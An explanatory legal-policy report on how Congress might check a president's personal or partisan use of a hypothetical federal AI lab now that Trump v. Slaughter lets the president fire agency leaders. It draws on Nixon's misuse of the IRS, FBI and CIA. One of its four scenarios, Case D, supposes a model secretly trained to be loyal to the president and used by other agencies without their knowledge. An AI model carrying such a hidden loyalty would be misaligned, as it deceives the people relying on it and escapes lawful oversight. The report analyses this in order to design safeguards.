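# Checks on presidential use of a federal AI lab when the president can fire its leaders

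## Why can Congress no longer protect a federal AI lab's leaders from being fired?

A federal AI lab is a developer of the most capable AI systems that the United States government owns or directs. No such lab exists. Private companies build the leading systems, and the government is one of their customers. In 2026 there was talk of the government taking equity stakes in those companies, which brought the idea somewhat nearer, but a minority stake would fall well short of making a company a federal AI lab. A company or agency would become one if officials who answer to the president controlled it, either by choosing its managers or by deciding which systems it trains and who may use them.

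Congress could set up a federal AI lab as a new agency under one director or a board, or put it inside a department, much as contractors run the nuclear weapons laboratories for the Department of Energy. It could also charter a corporation and let the president appoint the directors. In each case the president would be at the top of the chain of command over systems that can read, write and plan at a scale no human staff could match. A president might want to put these systems to personal or partisan use, meaning use that serves the president's private interests or a party's electoral interests rather than a purpose set by law.

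Four cases show what that could look like, and every safeguard has to face the same four.

- **Case A: files on opponents and journalists.** The White House asks the lab to run its models over government records and public data and compile profiles of hostile senators, donors and reporters.
- **Case B: election messages.** The lab writes persuasive messages, fitted to individual voters, for the president's party.
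- **Case C: private business.** The lab's systems draft filings for a lawsuit that the president is fighting as a private citizen, or analyse a deal that the president's family company is negotiating.
- **Case D: a loyal model.** The lab secretly trains a model to serve the president personally, and other agencies then use it without knowing.

Cases A to C are misuses of a finished system, and each involves a request and an output that somebody might find. Case D happens earlier, during training, and the damage affects everyone who later relies on the model.

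For most of a century, when Congress wanted to limit a president's control over a sensitive function, it usually gave the function to a board with members from both parties. The members had removal protection, a rule that lets the president dismiss an official only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. The bodies that regulate trade, labour relations and nuclear power all followed some version of this design. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended this protection for agencies that exercise executive power.

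### What the Court decided

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and a 1914 statute allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of these causes, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which followed a 1935 precedent on the same statute. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three.

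Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in one president and charges that president with seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. Nobody can execute all the laws alone, so the president needs subordinates, who in Roberts's view use the president's power and have none of their own. If they could use it against the president's wishes, the country would in effect have several executives, an arrangement the framers knew from the state governments and chose not to copy. On this reasoning, the president must be free to dismiss them for any reason.

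Roberts supported this with the record of the first Congress. When it set up the first departments in 1789, it worded the statutes to assume that the president already had the removal power, and it struck out language that might have seemed to grant it. This matters because Congress can limit a power it granted, but not one that comes from the Constitution itself, such as the pardon or the veto.

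Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented with Justices Kagan and Jackson, disputed nearly all of this. She pointed out that the Constitution contains no clause on removal. She read the 1789 debate as being about whether the president had a removal power at all, which left open whether Congress could limit it. She also thought that the elected branches should make the tradeoffs between accountability and impartiality.

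In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a unanimous Court upheld the protection of FTC commissioners from being fired, on the theory that the commission exercised no executive power, only "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" functions. Roberts treated this theory as a fiction that later cases had already largely abandoned, and wrote that if anything more remained of the decision, the Court overruled it. His conclusion rested on three FTC powers, each of which the Court called executive. The FTC issues rules that bind private firms, investigates firms and judges cases against them in-house, and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States.

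The majority declined to define the outer bounds of executive power, and it left open whether its rule covers judges on specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court. It said that its opinion should not be read to cast doubt on the Federal Reserve. One part of the old doctrine survives, so the rule does not apply to a body that exercises no executive power. The majority did not discuss inferior officers, who work under a superior other than the president, or the career civil service.

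### Would an AI lab fall under the rule?

The FTC regulates by issuing rules, judging cases and suing, and a lab that trains models might do none of these. Roberts wrote in one passage that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. A lawyer defending a lab director's protection from being fired would start with that passage, since the lab would not regulate anyone.

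Congress probably could not protect the lab's leaders on the ground that the lab regulates no one. The majority's main precedent, *Myers v. United States* (1926), arose when President Wilson fired a postmaster in Portland, Oregon. A postmaster runs a public service and regulates no one, yet Slaughter herself conceded that the president must be able to fire such an officer at will. A lab that spends appropriated money to train AI systems, and supplies them to the army, the intelligence agencies and federal investigators, would be carrying out statutes in much the same way as a postmaster. Military work would make protection even harder to justify, since even Justice Sotomayor accepted that the Court could step in if Congress kept a president from carrying out the office's own functions in war or foreign affairs. Protection for a single director would have failed even before *Slaughter*, because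 in 2020 the Court struck down removal protection for the sole head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

Some of a lab's work might fall outside the rule. The majority repeated a distinction from a 1976 case between the power to seek relief in court and powers of an "investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. It added that Congress may set up independent bodies to assist with its own functions. A lab that only did research, tested other developers' models and reported its findings to Congress would have a fair claim to protecting its leaders from being fired. Congress might then split the work between a protected research body and an ordinary agency that runs models for the government.

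The split would help less than it seems to, because cases A, B and C all happen on the operating side, where leaders would have no protection. Case D happens in training, so protecting the research body's leaders could help there, but only if building the government's working models counted as research. That is doubtful, because once agencies depend on a model daily, training it looks like part of executing their programmes.

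Congress might also be able to protect the lab's director by placing the lab inside a department, where the director might count as an inferior officer. The Court upheld limits on removing some inferior officers in 1886 and 1988. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), however, the Court had confined that exception to officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. The director of a frontier AI lab would hardly fit that description. It is also unclear whether the exception will last, because Roberts's argument rests on an unbroken chain of dependence from the president down to the lowest officers. Sotomayor warned that this reasoning extends to inferior officers and perhaps civil servants, which affects whether a lab's staff could refuse an order.

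### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, in another opinion by Roberts, the Supreme Court upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). President Trump had tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud. The Court voted five to four to leave her in office while her case continued. It held that the statute entitled her to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. It also held that the protection was constitutional because the founding generation had kept the First Bank of the United States (1791) out of the president's control, and Congress had done the same with the Second Bank (1816).

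The Federal Reserve is the only exception to the general rule so far, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that another agency may need a founding-era analogue to qualify. An AI lab has no obvious one. In *Slaughter*, Sotomayor offered three early bodies as models of partial independence: a commission on Revolutionary War debts, the board of the Mint and the commission that bought back federal debt. Roberts rejected all three because the president could remove their members.

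Congress might try to protect the lab's leaders by placing the lab in the Federal Reserve, but the Supreme Court seems to have anticipated that kind of move. It said in a footnote that it was not suggesting Congress could give the Federal Reserve additional regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

Given the talk of equity stakes, the old banks might suggest a different design. Private stockholders chose 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors, and the president could appoint and remove only the other five. A president would find it hard to purge a company whose private shareholders picked most of its board. But the government would not control such a company, so it would hardly be a federal lab.

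The other familiar features of an independent agency wouldn't do much by themselves either. If the president can fire an official at will, a long fixed term only sets the latest date by which the official must leave. A rule that no more than three of five members may belong to one party limits whom the president can appoint, but it doesn't stop the president from firing everyone in the other party. The March 2025 firings at the FTC, for example, left two commissioners, both Republicans.

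### Firing an official and giving a lawful order

The power to fire officials is separate from the power to tell them what to do, and *Slaughter* did not free the president to order an official to break the law. Suppose a statute forbids the lab to compile files on journalists, and the president orders the director to compile them anyway. The director refuses, so the president fires the director and appoints another, who also refuses and is fired. The president then appoints a third director, who agrees to compile the files.

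Nothing in the decision stops a president from firing two directors who refuse to violate a statute and replacing them with a third who will. The majority recounted that Andrew Jackson dismissed hundreds of officials for personal and partisan reasons, and that his fiercest critics conceded he had the power to do so. But the third director would still be breaking the law, because the president's power to fire officials does not change what the law allows them to do. Roberts closed by writing that the president is "not all powerful", and he cited the cases in which the Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills and made President Nixon hand over the White House tapes.

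This gives hard prohibitions an advantage over looser instructions. If Congress told the lab only to use its computers in the public interest, the director would have to decide what that meant, and a director whom the president can fire at will would tend to adopt the president's view, even if no one was ever fired. In *Cook* the Supreme Court observed that if any misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, a governor would have that in mind when deciding "what to say and how to vote". The head of an AI lab would face the same pressure, with no protection from removal at all.

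### The case for letting the president fire the lab's leaders

Roberts's argument from accountability in *Slaughter* is serious, and it applies with some force to AI. When one elected person is responsible for the executive branch, voters know whom to blame and can vote that person out. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that dividing executive power tends to conceal faults, because each participant can blame the others. A lab director with a fourteen-year term and control over the most capable AI systems in the country would hold a great deal of power without having been elected. Such a director could misuse the lab too, in ways much like those in the four cases.

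Removal protection could also keep a director suspected of serious wrongdoing in office while the courts decide the case. In the *Cook* litigation, the Federal Reserve governor was still in office ten months after the president tried to fire her, and no court had yet found whether the allegation against her was true. That delay may be tolerable for the sake of stable monetary policy. Ten months could be far too long if a lab's director were suspected of leaking model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it).

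The majority also said that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over it, quoting a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, then an academic and now one of the dissenters. On this view, protecting the lab's leaders would put the lab under the influence of different politicians, whom voters would find harder to identify. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority and wrote separately, added that the officials protected from firing were never the neutral experts that textbooks describe. William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, seems to have owed his post mainly to party loyalty, and perhaps to his ties to a lumber industry that the FTC had investigated.

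These points are stronger arguments against a lab that answers to nobody than against checks on particular uses, because voters can hold a president accountable only for what they find out. Hamilton himself listed the chance to discover misconduct among the people's main safeguards. Voters would not know about files on journalists in a classified system or a model with a hidden loyalty. Targeted election messages would influence the voters themselves, and a second-term president will not face them again. Gorsuch supported the ruling but wrote that electoral accountability cannot be the only check.

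### What Congress has left

The Congressional Research Service lists several options that Congress still appears to have. Congress can take back powers it gave an agency, abolish the agency, or split it up and distribute its functions elsewhere. It can require Senate consent for appointments, which gives senators some say over who replaces a dismissed director. It can also require an agency to follow set procedures before acting, and the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of procedural rules that apply generally. For agencies run by boards, Congress can require quorums or supermajority votes. The Congressional Research Service notes that agencies under such rules may act slowly or fail to act at all.

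For their article "Faithful Agencies" (abstract in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*), Brian Feinstein, Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs searched the US Code for provisions that help an agency hold to the aims of the Congress that created it. They sort these "fidelity structures" into financing arrangements, personnel rules, internal architecture and external linkages, and they recommend combining several at once. The checks that people propose for a federal AI lab fit these categories fairly well. Budget controls are a financing arrangement, protection for staff who refuse unlawful orders is a personnel rule, and a requirement that two officials sign off is internal architecture. Judges, outside auditors and reports to Congress are external linkages.

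Feinstein, Freeman and Jacobs also mapped these devices across every executive department and nine major independent agencies. According to a summary in Notice & Comment, Congress has tended to use fewer of them where an agency's heads had removal protection. A Congress that trusted removal protection had less reason to add other safeguards. As a result, some agencies known for their independence may now be among the least independent. A drafter who copied the statute of the FTC or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for an AI lab would risk copying a design that relied mainly on a protection that is now gone.

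Keeping the old removal protection and hoping the Court upholds it would be worse. In earlier cases the Court struck out the invalid removal protection and left the rest of the statute in force. If Congress gave a lab broad powers and protected its leaders, the lab would most likely end up with the same powers under a director whom the president can fire. Congress could try to specify that the powers lapse if the Court strikes down the protection, but then the whole lab would depend on the outcome of a lawsuit.

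Gorsuch described a ratchet in which Congress can hand over a power by a simple majority but needs two-thirds of both houses to recover it, because a president who wants to keep the power will veto any attempt to take it back. Safeguards for a lab would therefore have to go into the law that creates it, before a president has control of the lab and a reason to veto them.

Five questions help to compare the possible safeguards, and each of them can be put to all four cases:

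1. **Does the check act before or after the harm?** A prosecution years later does little for a journalist whose file has already circulated, or for an election that is already over.
2. **Who must know about the misuse for the check to work?** A lawsuit needs a plaintiff who has found out, whereas a technical lock can work when nobody suspects anything.
3. **Who enforces it?** That might be a court, a committee of Congress, a technician with one of two keys, or a prosecutor who works for the same president.
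4. **What happens when the president fires that person?** The check may pass to a more willing successor, or it may stall until someone with independent authority acts.
5. **Is it constitutional?** A rule that amounts to removal protection under another name would probably share its fate, and some of the other substitutes come close to powers that the Constitution gives to the president directly.

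## How did Nixon use the IRS, the FBI and the CIA, and what did the reforms change?

Richard Nixon, president from 1969 to 1974, could fire the heads of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the FBI and the CIA at will, because none of them had removal protection. A federal AI lab would be in a similar position after *Slaughter*, which makes his attempts to use these agencies against political opponents a close comparison. Those attempts are also unusually well documented. Nixon taped his own conversations, and the House Judiciary Committee gathered documents and sworn statements in 1974 while considering his impeachment. A Senate committee led by Frank Church (the Church Committee) investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976.

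Some officials refused what the White House wanted and others went along with it, sometimes inside the same agency.

### The IRS: a secret unit and a list in a safe

In 1969 the IRS set up a secret unit, later called the Special Service Staff, to look into the taxes of political activists. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found no evidence that the White House ordered it, but the IRS had come under less direct pressure. In June 1969 Nixon's adviser Arthur Burns told the IRS commissioner, Randolph Thrower, that the president feared tax-exempt money was paying for groups that stirred up riots. Nine days later a Senate subcommittee berated a senior IRS official, Leon Green, for doing too little about activists. Green recommended the new unit the same day.

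The IRS unit let other agencies choose its targets. The FBI sent a list of 2,300 organisations sorted into "Old Left," "New Left" and "Right Wing". The Justice Department sent printouts with at least 10,000 names, including prominent citizens it thought might help calm a riot. The unit did not know why these citizens were listed and opened files on them too. It targeted 8,000 people and 3,000 groups, including the Ford Foundation and fifty branches of the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation.

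Green and his superior had planned a safeguard. The unit could only refer cases to local tax offices, which they expected to reject any case without tax merits, but the offices rarely did. When Detroit rejected a case, the head of the unit remarked that it was one of "very few" refusals. An auditor in San Francisco examined a civil liberties library although he thought the unit's allegations did not justify an audit. A revenue officer in Los Angeles pursued a man for not filing returns that would have earned him a refund, and another officer investigated a woman who merely shared a name with an activist's wife. The effort produced 225 referrals and a little over $600,000 in tax assessments, about $500,000 of it from four cases.

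The unit lasted until 1973, when a new commissioner, Donald Alexander, learned of it shortly after taking office and abolished it. The IRS had come under similar pressure before Nixon. In 1961, President Kennedy remarked at a press conference that the IRS surely looked into the funding of right-wing groups, and the next day the agency began drawing up a list of organisations to examine.

The Special Service Staff was an example of case A that relied on paper files. It had checked only about half the names on its list when it closed, partly because it was short of staff. A federal AI lab could work through a list of that size very quickly. It also would not need the cooperation of dozens of local offices, though in this case the offices cooperated readily.

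The White House also made direct requests, which the commissioners resisted. In early 1970 H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, had an aide obtain an IRS report on the brother of Governor George Wallace, a rival for the presidency. The IRS handed it over believing that Nixon wanted it, and within weeks a newspaper column quoted confidential IRS findings. Commissioner Thrower and his chief counsel then warned Haldeman that unauthorised disclosure was a crime. Later that year the White House wanted to put John Caulfield, who handled security for the president's office, in charge of an IRS enforcement branch. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Statement of Information* (1974), Thrower said he would resign if this happened, and the White House dropped the idea. In January 1971 Thrower asked to see Nixon about political influence on the IRS, was told that a meeting was unnecessary,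 and resigned.

His successor, Johnnie Walters, got the job because Attorney General John Mitchell had promised that Walters would cooperate. On 11 September 1972, eight weeks before the election, White House counsel John Dean gave Walters a list of people who worked for or gave money to George McGovern, the Democratic candidate, and asked the IRS to investigate them. Walters answered that this would be disastrous for the IRS and the administration. Two days later he showed the list to George Shultz, the treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in his safe. When Dean rang again and asked whether the IRS could investigate fifty, sixty or seventy of the names, Walters and Shultz again agreed to do nothing. In July 1973 Walters gave the list to Congress's joint tax committee, whose staff found no evidence that the IRS had screened anyone on it because of White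 House pressure.

The Nixon Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting* for 15 September 1972 contains Nixon's reaction. He looks forward to having the Justice Department and the IRS "totally under our control". He says Walters is finished the day after the election, and Shultz will go too unless he clears out his subordinates. Dean complains that there is not "a dime's worth of difference" between Walters and Thrower, and that appointees who seem loyal are soon "captured" by the bureaucracy. The men agree to wait until after the election to avoid a scandal. Watergate had overtaken these plans by the time Walters left on 30 April 1973, and according to Time's *More Evidence*, Shultz had wanted him to stay.

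Nixon replaced an unwilling commissioner with a man he expected to comply, but the new commissioner also refused. Part of the reason is that, according to the journal Tax Notes, a 1952 reform had left the IRS with only one political appointee. In a paper held by the UNC Libraries, the White House complained of the results: it could not get information on its "political enemies", prompt audits or place Nixon supporters in the agency.

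But the White House did not always need the commissioner. Vernon Acree, an assistant commissioner, gave Caulfield tax information on the evangelist Billy Graham, on John Wayne and eight other entertainers, and on a campaign worker whose loyalty Caulfield doubted. Dean said on the tape that with Acree there, he "didn't have to go through Walters or anyone else". The White House lost this source only because the administration promoted Acree to run the customs service. IRS leaders also partly yielded to pressure. After repeated inquiries from Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman, the IRS interviewed Lawrence O'Brien, the Democratic Party's chairman, in the summer of 1972, although it closed the case by the end of August.

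Acree's role is the most relevant to a federal AI lab. Two commissioners in a row refused improper requests, but Acree, one willing subordinate with access to the files, still gave the White House information from them. An engineer who could query the lab's models alone, without leaving a record, would be in a similar position and could give the White House far more.

### The Huston Plan

On 5 June 1970 Nixon called in J. Edgar Hoover of the FBI, Richard Helms of the CIA and the heads of the military intelligence agencies. He told them to get better information on domestic dissenters and any foreign influence on them. Their report, as the Church Committee described it, offered options that ran from doing nothing to violating Americans' civil liberties. Tom Charles Huston, the White House aide who had earlier urged Nixon to have the IRS examine left-wing groups, recommended the extreme options,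 including opening mail and breaking into buildings. He told Nixon in writing that the break-ins would be illegal, but Nixon approved the plan.

All the agency heads signed the report, and only Hoover attached objections. The FBI had used the same methods for decades, but Hoover had cut back on them in the 1960s and did not want his bureau to take the blame if they came to light. After Nixon approved the plan, Hoover went to Mitchell, whom nobody had consulted, and Mitchell also opposed it. Nixon revoked his approval five days after giving it.

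Hoover could block the plan because Nixon found him very hard to fire. No law protected him, but he had run the FBI for 46 years and had a large following in Congress and the press. Few directors of a new AI lab would have that kind of standing. Despite his objection, agencies went on carrying out some of the recommendations, according to AARC's *Huston Plan*, an archive's introduction to the hearings. The CIA had been opening letters to and from the Soviet Union since the 1950s and continued until 1973.

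### Using the CIA to stop the FBI

Hoover died in May 1972, and Nixon made L. Patrick Gray, a loyal outsider, acting director of the FBI. On 17 June police caught burglars in the Democratic National Committee's offices in the Watergate building. Within a week the FBI was tracing their money towards Nixon's campaign.

The Nixon Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting* for 23 June records Haldeman telling the president that the FBI was "not under control". He proposed that Vernon Walters, deputy director of the CIA and no relation to the tax commissioner, call Gray and tell him to stay out of the matter. Haldeman explained that Gray wanted to help but "doesn't have any basis for doing it". The CIA could supply one, and agents on the case already suspected that the burglary was a CIA operation. Nixon agreed and suggested saying that the investigation might reopen the Bay of Pigs affair,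 the CIA's failed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

Vernon Walters took the message to Gray that afternoon, and for nearly two weeks Gray held back interviews about the money. Gray's agents pressed him to continue, and he asked the CIA to put its request in writing. On 6 July Walters told Gray that he had no basis for asking the FBI to stop.

The CIA later defended its conduct in a letter to the Senate, filed as the CIA's *Memorandum for Deputy Director Walters from Director Richard Helms* (1973). The agency pointed out that Helms told Gray on 22 June that the CIA had no part in Watergate, and that within days he cleared the FBI to investigate two men linked to the money. But in a note of 28 June, Helms asked that the FBI "desist from expanding this investigation" into areas that might touch CIA operations. The agency attributed this request to fear of leaks. On the same day Gray agreed to cancel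 interviews with two CIA officers, though the order reached the field office after agents had already questioned one of them.

Gray could not easily check the false cover story that a CIA operation was at risk, so it gave him a respectable reason to do what he already wanted to do. Such a story would also be hard to check at an AI lab with classified contracts, where claims of secrecy would be common and mostly true. Besides delaying the investigation, Gray passed FBI files on the case to Dean and burned papers from a Watergate conspirator's safe. He resigned in April 1973 when this came out.

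### Operation CHAOS

The CIA's spying on Americans at home began before Nixon. In August 1967, as anti-war protests and urban riots spread, President Johnson wanted to know whether foreign governments were behind them. The CIA set up a group to find out and named the work Operation CHAOS. The 1947 law that created the agency gave it no internal-security functions, and its director, Richard Helms, knew this. When a presidential commission on the riots asked for help, Helms offered only information on foreign connections, according to the Rockefeller Commission, which President Ford appointed in 1975 to examine the CIA's domestic activities. The CIA went on to supply 26 reports, some largely about domestic dissidents.

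The CIA's analysts kept finding little sign of foreign control, and two presidents responded by asking for more work. No director refused, and nobody outside the agency could object. By the time the programme ended, the CIA had files on about 7,200 Americans. William Colby, who became director in 1973, narrowed the programme and closed it in March 1974, nine months before the *New York Times* made it public.

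The 1947 law barred the CIA from internal security work, but it did not define internal security, set a penalty for violations or give anyone outside the agency a way to check compliance. The project also began with a question that the CIA could lawfully ask. If a president asked a lab to look for foreign influence among government critics, the lab could drift into case A in the same way, without anyone deciding to break the law.

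### Disclosure, courts and the tapes

IRS officials' refusals stopped particular requests, but the public didn't know about them at the time. Walters kept the McGovern list in his safe for ten months, so Americans voted in November 1972 without knowing it existed. Accountability came later, from outside the agencies.

Some of the evidence of political interference at the IRS came from private lawsuits. The Center on Corporate Responsibility, a non-profit group, sued in May 1973, claiming that the IRS had refused it a tax exemption for political reasons. In December a federal court agreed, partly because the White House had not handed over documents the court had ordered it to produce. The court found that this failure raised an unmistakable inference of political intervention.

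The tapes mattered more. A former White House aide revealed the recording system in July 1973, and a year later the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to surrender the recordings a prosecutor had demanded. Three days after the ruling, the House Judiciary Committee approved an article of impeachment for obstructing justice by 27 votes to 11. A second article, covering misuse of the IRS and other agencies, passed by 28 to 10 (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *1974 Nixon Impeachment Hearings*, 1974). Most Republicans in Congress still defended Nixon. In August, the White House released the transcript of his 23 June 1972 conversation, and many of these Republicans promptly called on him to resign or face impeachment, according to the Miller Center's *The Smoking Gun* (2023). He resigned within days.

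This was luck as much as design, because no law required Nixon to record himself. An AI lab could routinely keep a comparable record of how its system is used in a tamper-evident log, where anyone checking can detect a later deletion or change. Congress would have to require such a log, because a president with something to hide would not.

### What Congress and the Justice Department changed

Between 1974 and 1978, Congress passed several laws in response to these abuses and to Nixon's refusal to spend money Congress had appropriated. Attorneys general and White House lawyers added their own rules. The reforms have very different legal bases.

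| Abuse | Reform | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| White House aides obtain tax returns | Tax Reform Act (1976), section 6103 of the tax code | Statute, with criminal penalties and a right to sue |
| Bugging without a warrant | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (1978) | Statute, applied by judges |
| FBI files on dissenters | Attorney General's guidelines for the FBI (1976) | Policy, which a later attorney general can rewrite |
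| Secret CIA operations abroad | Hughes-Ryan amendment (1974) | Statute, with reports to Congress |
| Refusal to spend appropriated money | Impoundment Control Act (1974) | Statute |
| Reprisals against civil servants | Civil Service Reform Act (1978) | Statute, enforced by a board with removal protection |
| Misconduct hidden inside agencies | Inspector General Act (1978) | Statute, but the president can remove the inspectors |
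| Nixon's dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor | Independent counsel law (1978) | Removal protection; the law lapsed in 1999 |
| White House pressure on investigators | Limits on White House contact with the Justice Department | Custom |

The tax law is the most exact of these reforms. Before 1976 the president set the rules on who could inspect a tax return, and the aide who fetched the Wallace report said afterwards that he had the president's authority to obtain certain returns. Section 6103 now makes every return confidential unless the statute itself allows the disclosure. A president can still ask for one, but only in a written request that he signs personally and that gives the taxpayer's name and the specific reason, and Congress's joint tax committee gets a report. An official who discloses a return unlawfully commits a felony, and the taxpayer can sue for damages. Caulfield phoned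 a friendly assistant commissioner, who would now risk prison for unlawfully giving him a return.

Rules like this also help officials who want to refuse a request. The Church Committee concluded that the IRS had little basis for resisting pressure, partly because no statute meaningfully limited its authority to gather general intelligence. Walters had to argue that complying with the request would be a disaster. Since 1998, a commissioner in his place could add that it is a crime for the president or White House staff to ask for an audit of a particular taxpayer.

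Some of the other laws cover less than they appear to. The Hughes-Ryan amendment bars the CIA from spending money on foreign operations unless the president finds them important to national security and reports them to Congress. But according to the Ford Library's copy of the Rockefeller Commission's findings, the amendment exempts operations intended solely to gather intelligence. CHAOS would therefore probably have fallen outside it.

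Two of the 1978 reforms protected officials from being fired without good cause, a protection that *Slaughter* has since struck down for agencies with executive power. The independent counsel had it until Congress let the law expire. So did the three members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from civil servants who say that an agency punished them unlawfully. In December 2025 a federal appeals court held that the president could fire the board's members at will, so civil servants keep their statutory rights, but the people who judge their cases now depend on the president for their jobs.

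Of the three agencies, the FBI had the weakest formal limits. Congress failed to agree on a charter for the bureau, and Attorney General Edward Levi's 1976 guidelines required some factual sign of criminal conduct before agents opened a full domestic security investigation. His successors rewrote the guidelines in 1983, 2002 and 2008, and each version gave agents more freedom. In 1976 Congress limited the FBI director to a single ten-year term, but the president can still dismiss a director at any time.

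### How the tax and FBI reforms fared in 2025 and 2026

The largest dispute over tax secrecy since 1976 concerned an April 2025 agreement by the IRS to help ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, find people through their tax records. The acting IRS commissioner, Melanie Krause, resigned soon afterwards. ICE requested information on about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS gave it addresses for about 47,000 of them. The agencies relied on an exception in section 6103 for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The exception requires the requesting agency to supply the taxpayer's name and address.

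Courts disagreed about this exception. In November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly halted the sharing in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*. In February 2026 she found that the IRS had broken the law more than 42,000 times by releasing addresses when ICE had not properly supplied an address. The same week, a federal appeals court refused to block the arrangement in a separate case brought by immigrant groups, reasoning that the exception could cover addresses.

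This dispute was about immigration policy, and nobody needed to show that the president had personal or partisan motives. Still, it tested the strongest of the Nixon-era reforms. The statute was precise enough for the plaintiffs to sue under it and for a judge to count the violations, but she issued her order three months after the addresses had been handed over.

A presidential memorandum of 25 September 2025 on political violence looks more like the events of 1969. It told the IRS commissioner to make sure that no tax-exempt group was financing such violence, and to refer any that were, along with their staff, to the Justice Department. A government may properly do that, and the stated target was violence rather than opinion. But Burns had also talked about riots when he spoke to Thrower, and the Special Service Staff grew out of that kind of concern. Section 6103 controls who sees a tax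 return but does much less to control how the IRS chooses whom to examine.

The custom of keeping the White House out of individual criminal cases weakened more. Since the late 1970s, administrations of both parties had issued memos that let only a few senior officials discuss pending cases with the Justice Department, though no statute required this. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court said that investigation and prosecution belong exclusively to the executive and that a president may discuss them with the attorney general. That leaves little room for a legal duty on the White House to stay out of cases.

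In September 2025 President Trump publicly urged Attorney General Pam Bondi to act against James Comey, a former FBI director, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general. The federal prosecutor in eastern Virginia, Erik Siebert, had just left under pressure after his office doubted it had a case. Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide and former personal lawyer of the president, replaced him within days and soon obtained indictments of Comey and James. In November a judge dismissed both cases, ruling that Halligan's appointment was unlawful, and the government appealed.

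Nixon wanted to go after his opponents' taxes "artfully", so as not to "create an issue", and he lost office because his actions were disclosed. Disclosure is a much weaker check on a president who gives such instructions in public. Siebert also lost his job far sooner than Walters, who kept his for seven months after refusing to act on Dean's list. The court acted because of a flaw in Halligan's appointment that a Senate-confirmed successor would not have had.

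Grand juries also acted as a check in that affair. When prosecutors tried to indict James again in December, two grand juries of ordinary citizens refused. To bring a criminal charge, prosecutors need the agreement of people the president cannot fire, but an AI lab could build a file on a journalist without approval from anyone outside the government.

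## Can Congress forbid the president to use the lab for personal or partisan ends?

Congress could outlaw such a file, the election messages, the private legal work and the loyal model. A ban would bind the president only if the Constitution lets Congress limit presidential power over the subject. Judges usually approach that question with Justice Robert Jackson's framework from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* (1952), the steel mill case that Roberts cited in *Slaughter*. President Truman had seized the mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

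### Jackson's framework and the four cases

Jackson had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general. He wrote that a president's powers "are not fixed but fluctuate" with what Congress has done, and he described three situations:

1. **Congress has authorised the act.** The president's authority is at its greatest, because it combines the president's own powers with everything Congress can delegate.
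2. **Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it.** The president must rely on independent powers, in a "zone of twilight" where Congress may share authority and events tend to decide the outcome.
3. **Congress has forbidden it, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is "at its lowest ebb". It consists of the president's own constitutional powers minus any that Congress has over the matter, so a court can side with the president only by holding that Congress may not act on the subject.

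Truman lost under the last of these. His lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had already passed three laws that dealt with such disputes in other ways.

If the lab's founding statute did not mention misuse, a president could argue that Congress had left the matter open. An express ban would remove that argument, so the president would need to rely on a power that Congress cannot limit. Besides the pardon and the veto, the Supreme Court in *Slaughter* listed recognition of foreign governments among these powers, and its 2024 decision in *Trump v. United States* put investigation and prosecution in the same group. The president's lawyers would try to justify each misuse as an exercise of one of these powers or of command of the armed forces.

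They would have almost no argument in case C, where the lab helps with the president's private business or lawsuits. Helping the president's family company is not one of the duties the Constitution gives the office. Congress also controls federal money and property, which would include the lab's computers.

The president's position is nearly as weak in Case B. The Constitution leaves congressional elections to the states and Congress, and a president's re-election campaign is a private undertaking. But presidents may speak to the public about their policies as part of the job, so a lawyer for the president would describe the messages to voters as public information. The dispute would then be about what the ban covers, and Congress can settle much of that by drafting the ban carefully.

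Case A is harder. A president who wanted a file on a reporter would call it a leak inquiry or a counterintelligence matter, then cite the 2024 decision. Jackson offers a partial answer. He would give a president "the widest latitude" in commanding force against "the outside world", but no such indulgence when a president turns it inward over a lawful domestic dispute. He was discussing a strike, so his reasoning applies to spying only by analogy. Long practice also supports Congress. Wiretap laws and the tax-secrecy law already limit the methods investigators may use, even though the executive chooses whom to prosecute. A ban on compiling files without any factual basis would probably survive, but a ban on ever examining a senator's contacts with a foreign intelligence service might well be struck down.

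In case D the president might argue that models used by the armed forces must obey the commander in chief. Jackson pointed out that "only Congress can provide him an army or navy to command", and that Congress also makes rules for governing the forces. Congress could therefore specify how the lab trains military models, much as it can specify what ships the navy buys. If it tried to tell commanders how to use a model in battle, it would come much closer to intruding on the president's own power. The argument also doesn't justify a secretly loyal model, which would go on serving one person after that person left office, whereas a model that follows the lawful chain of command would serve the next president.

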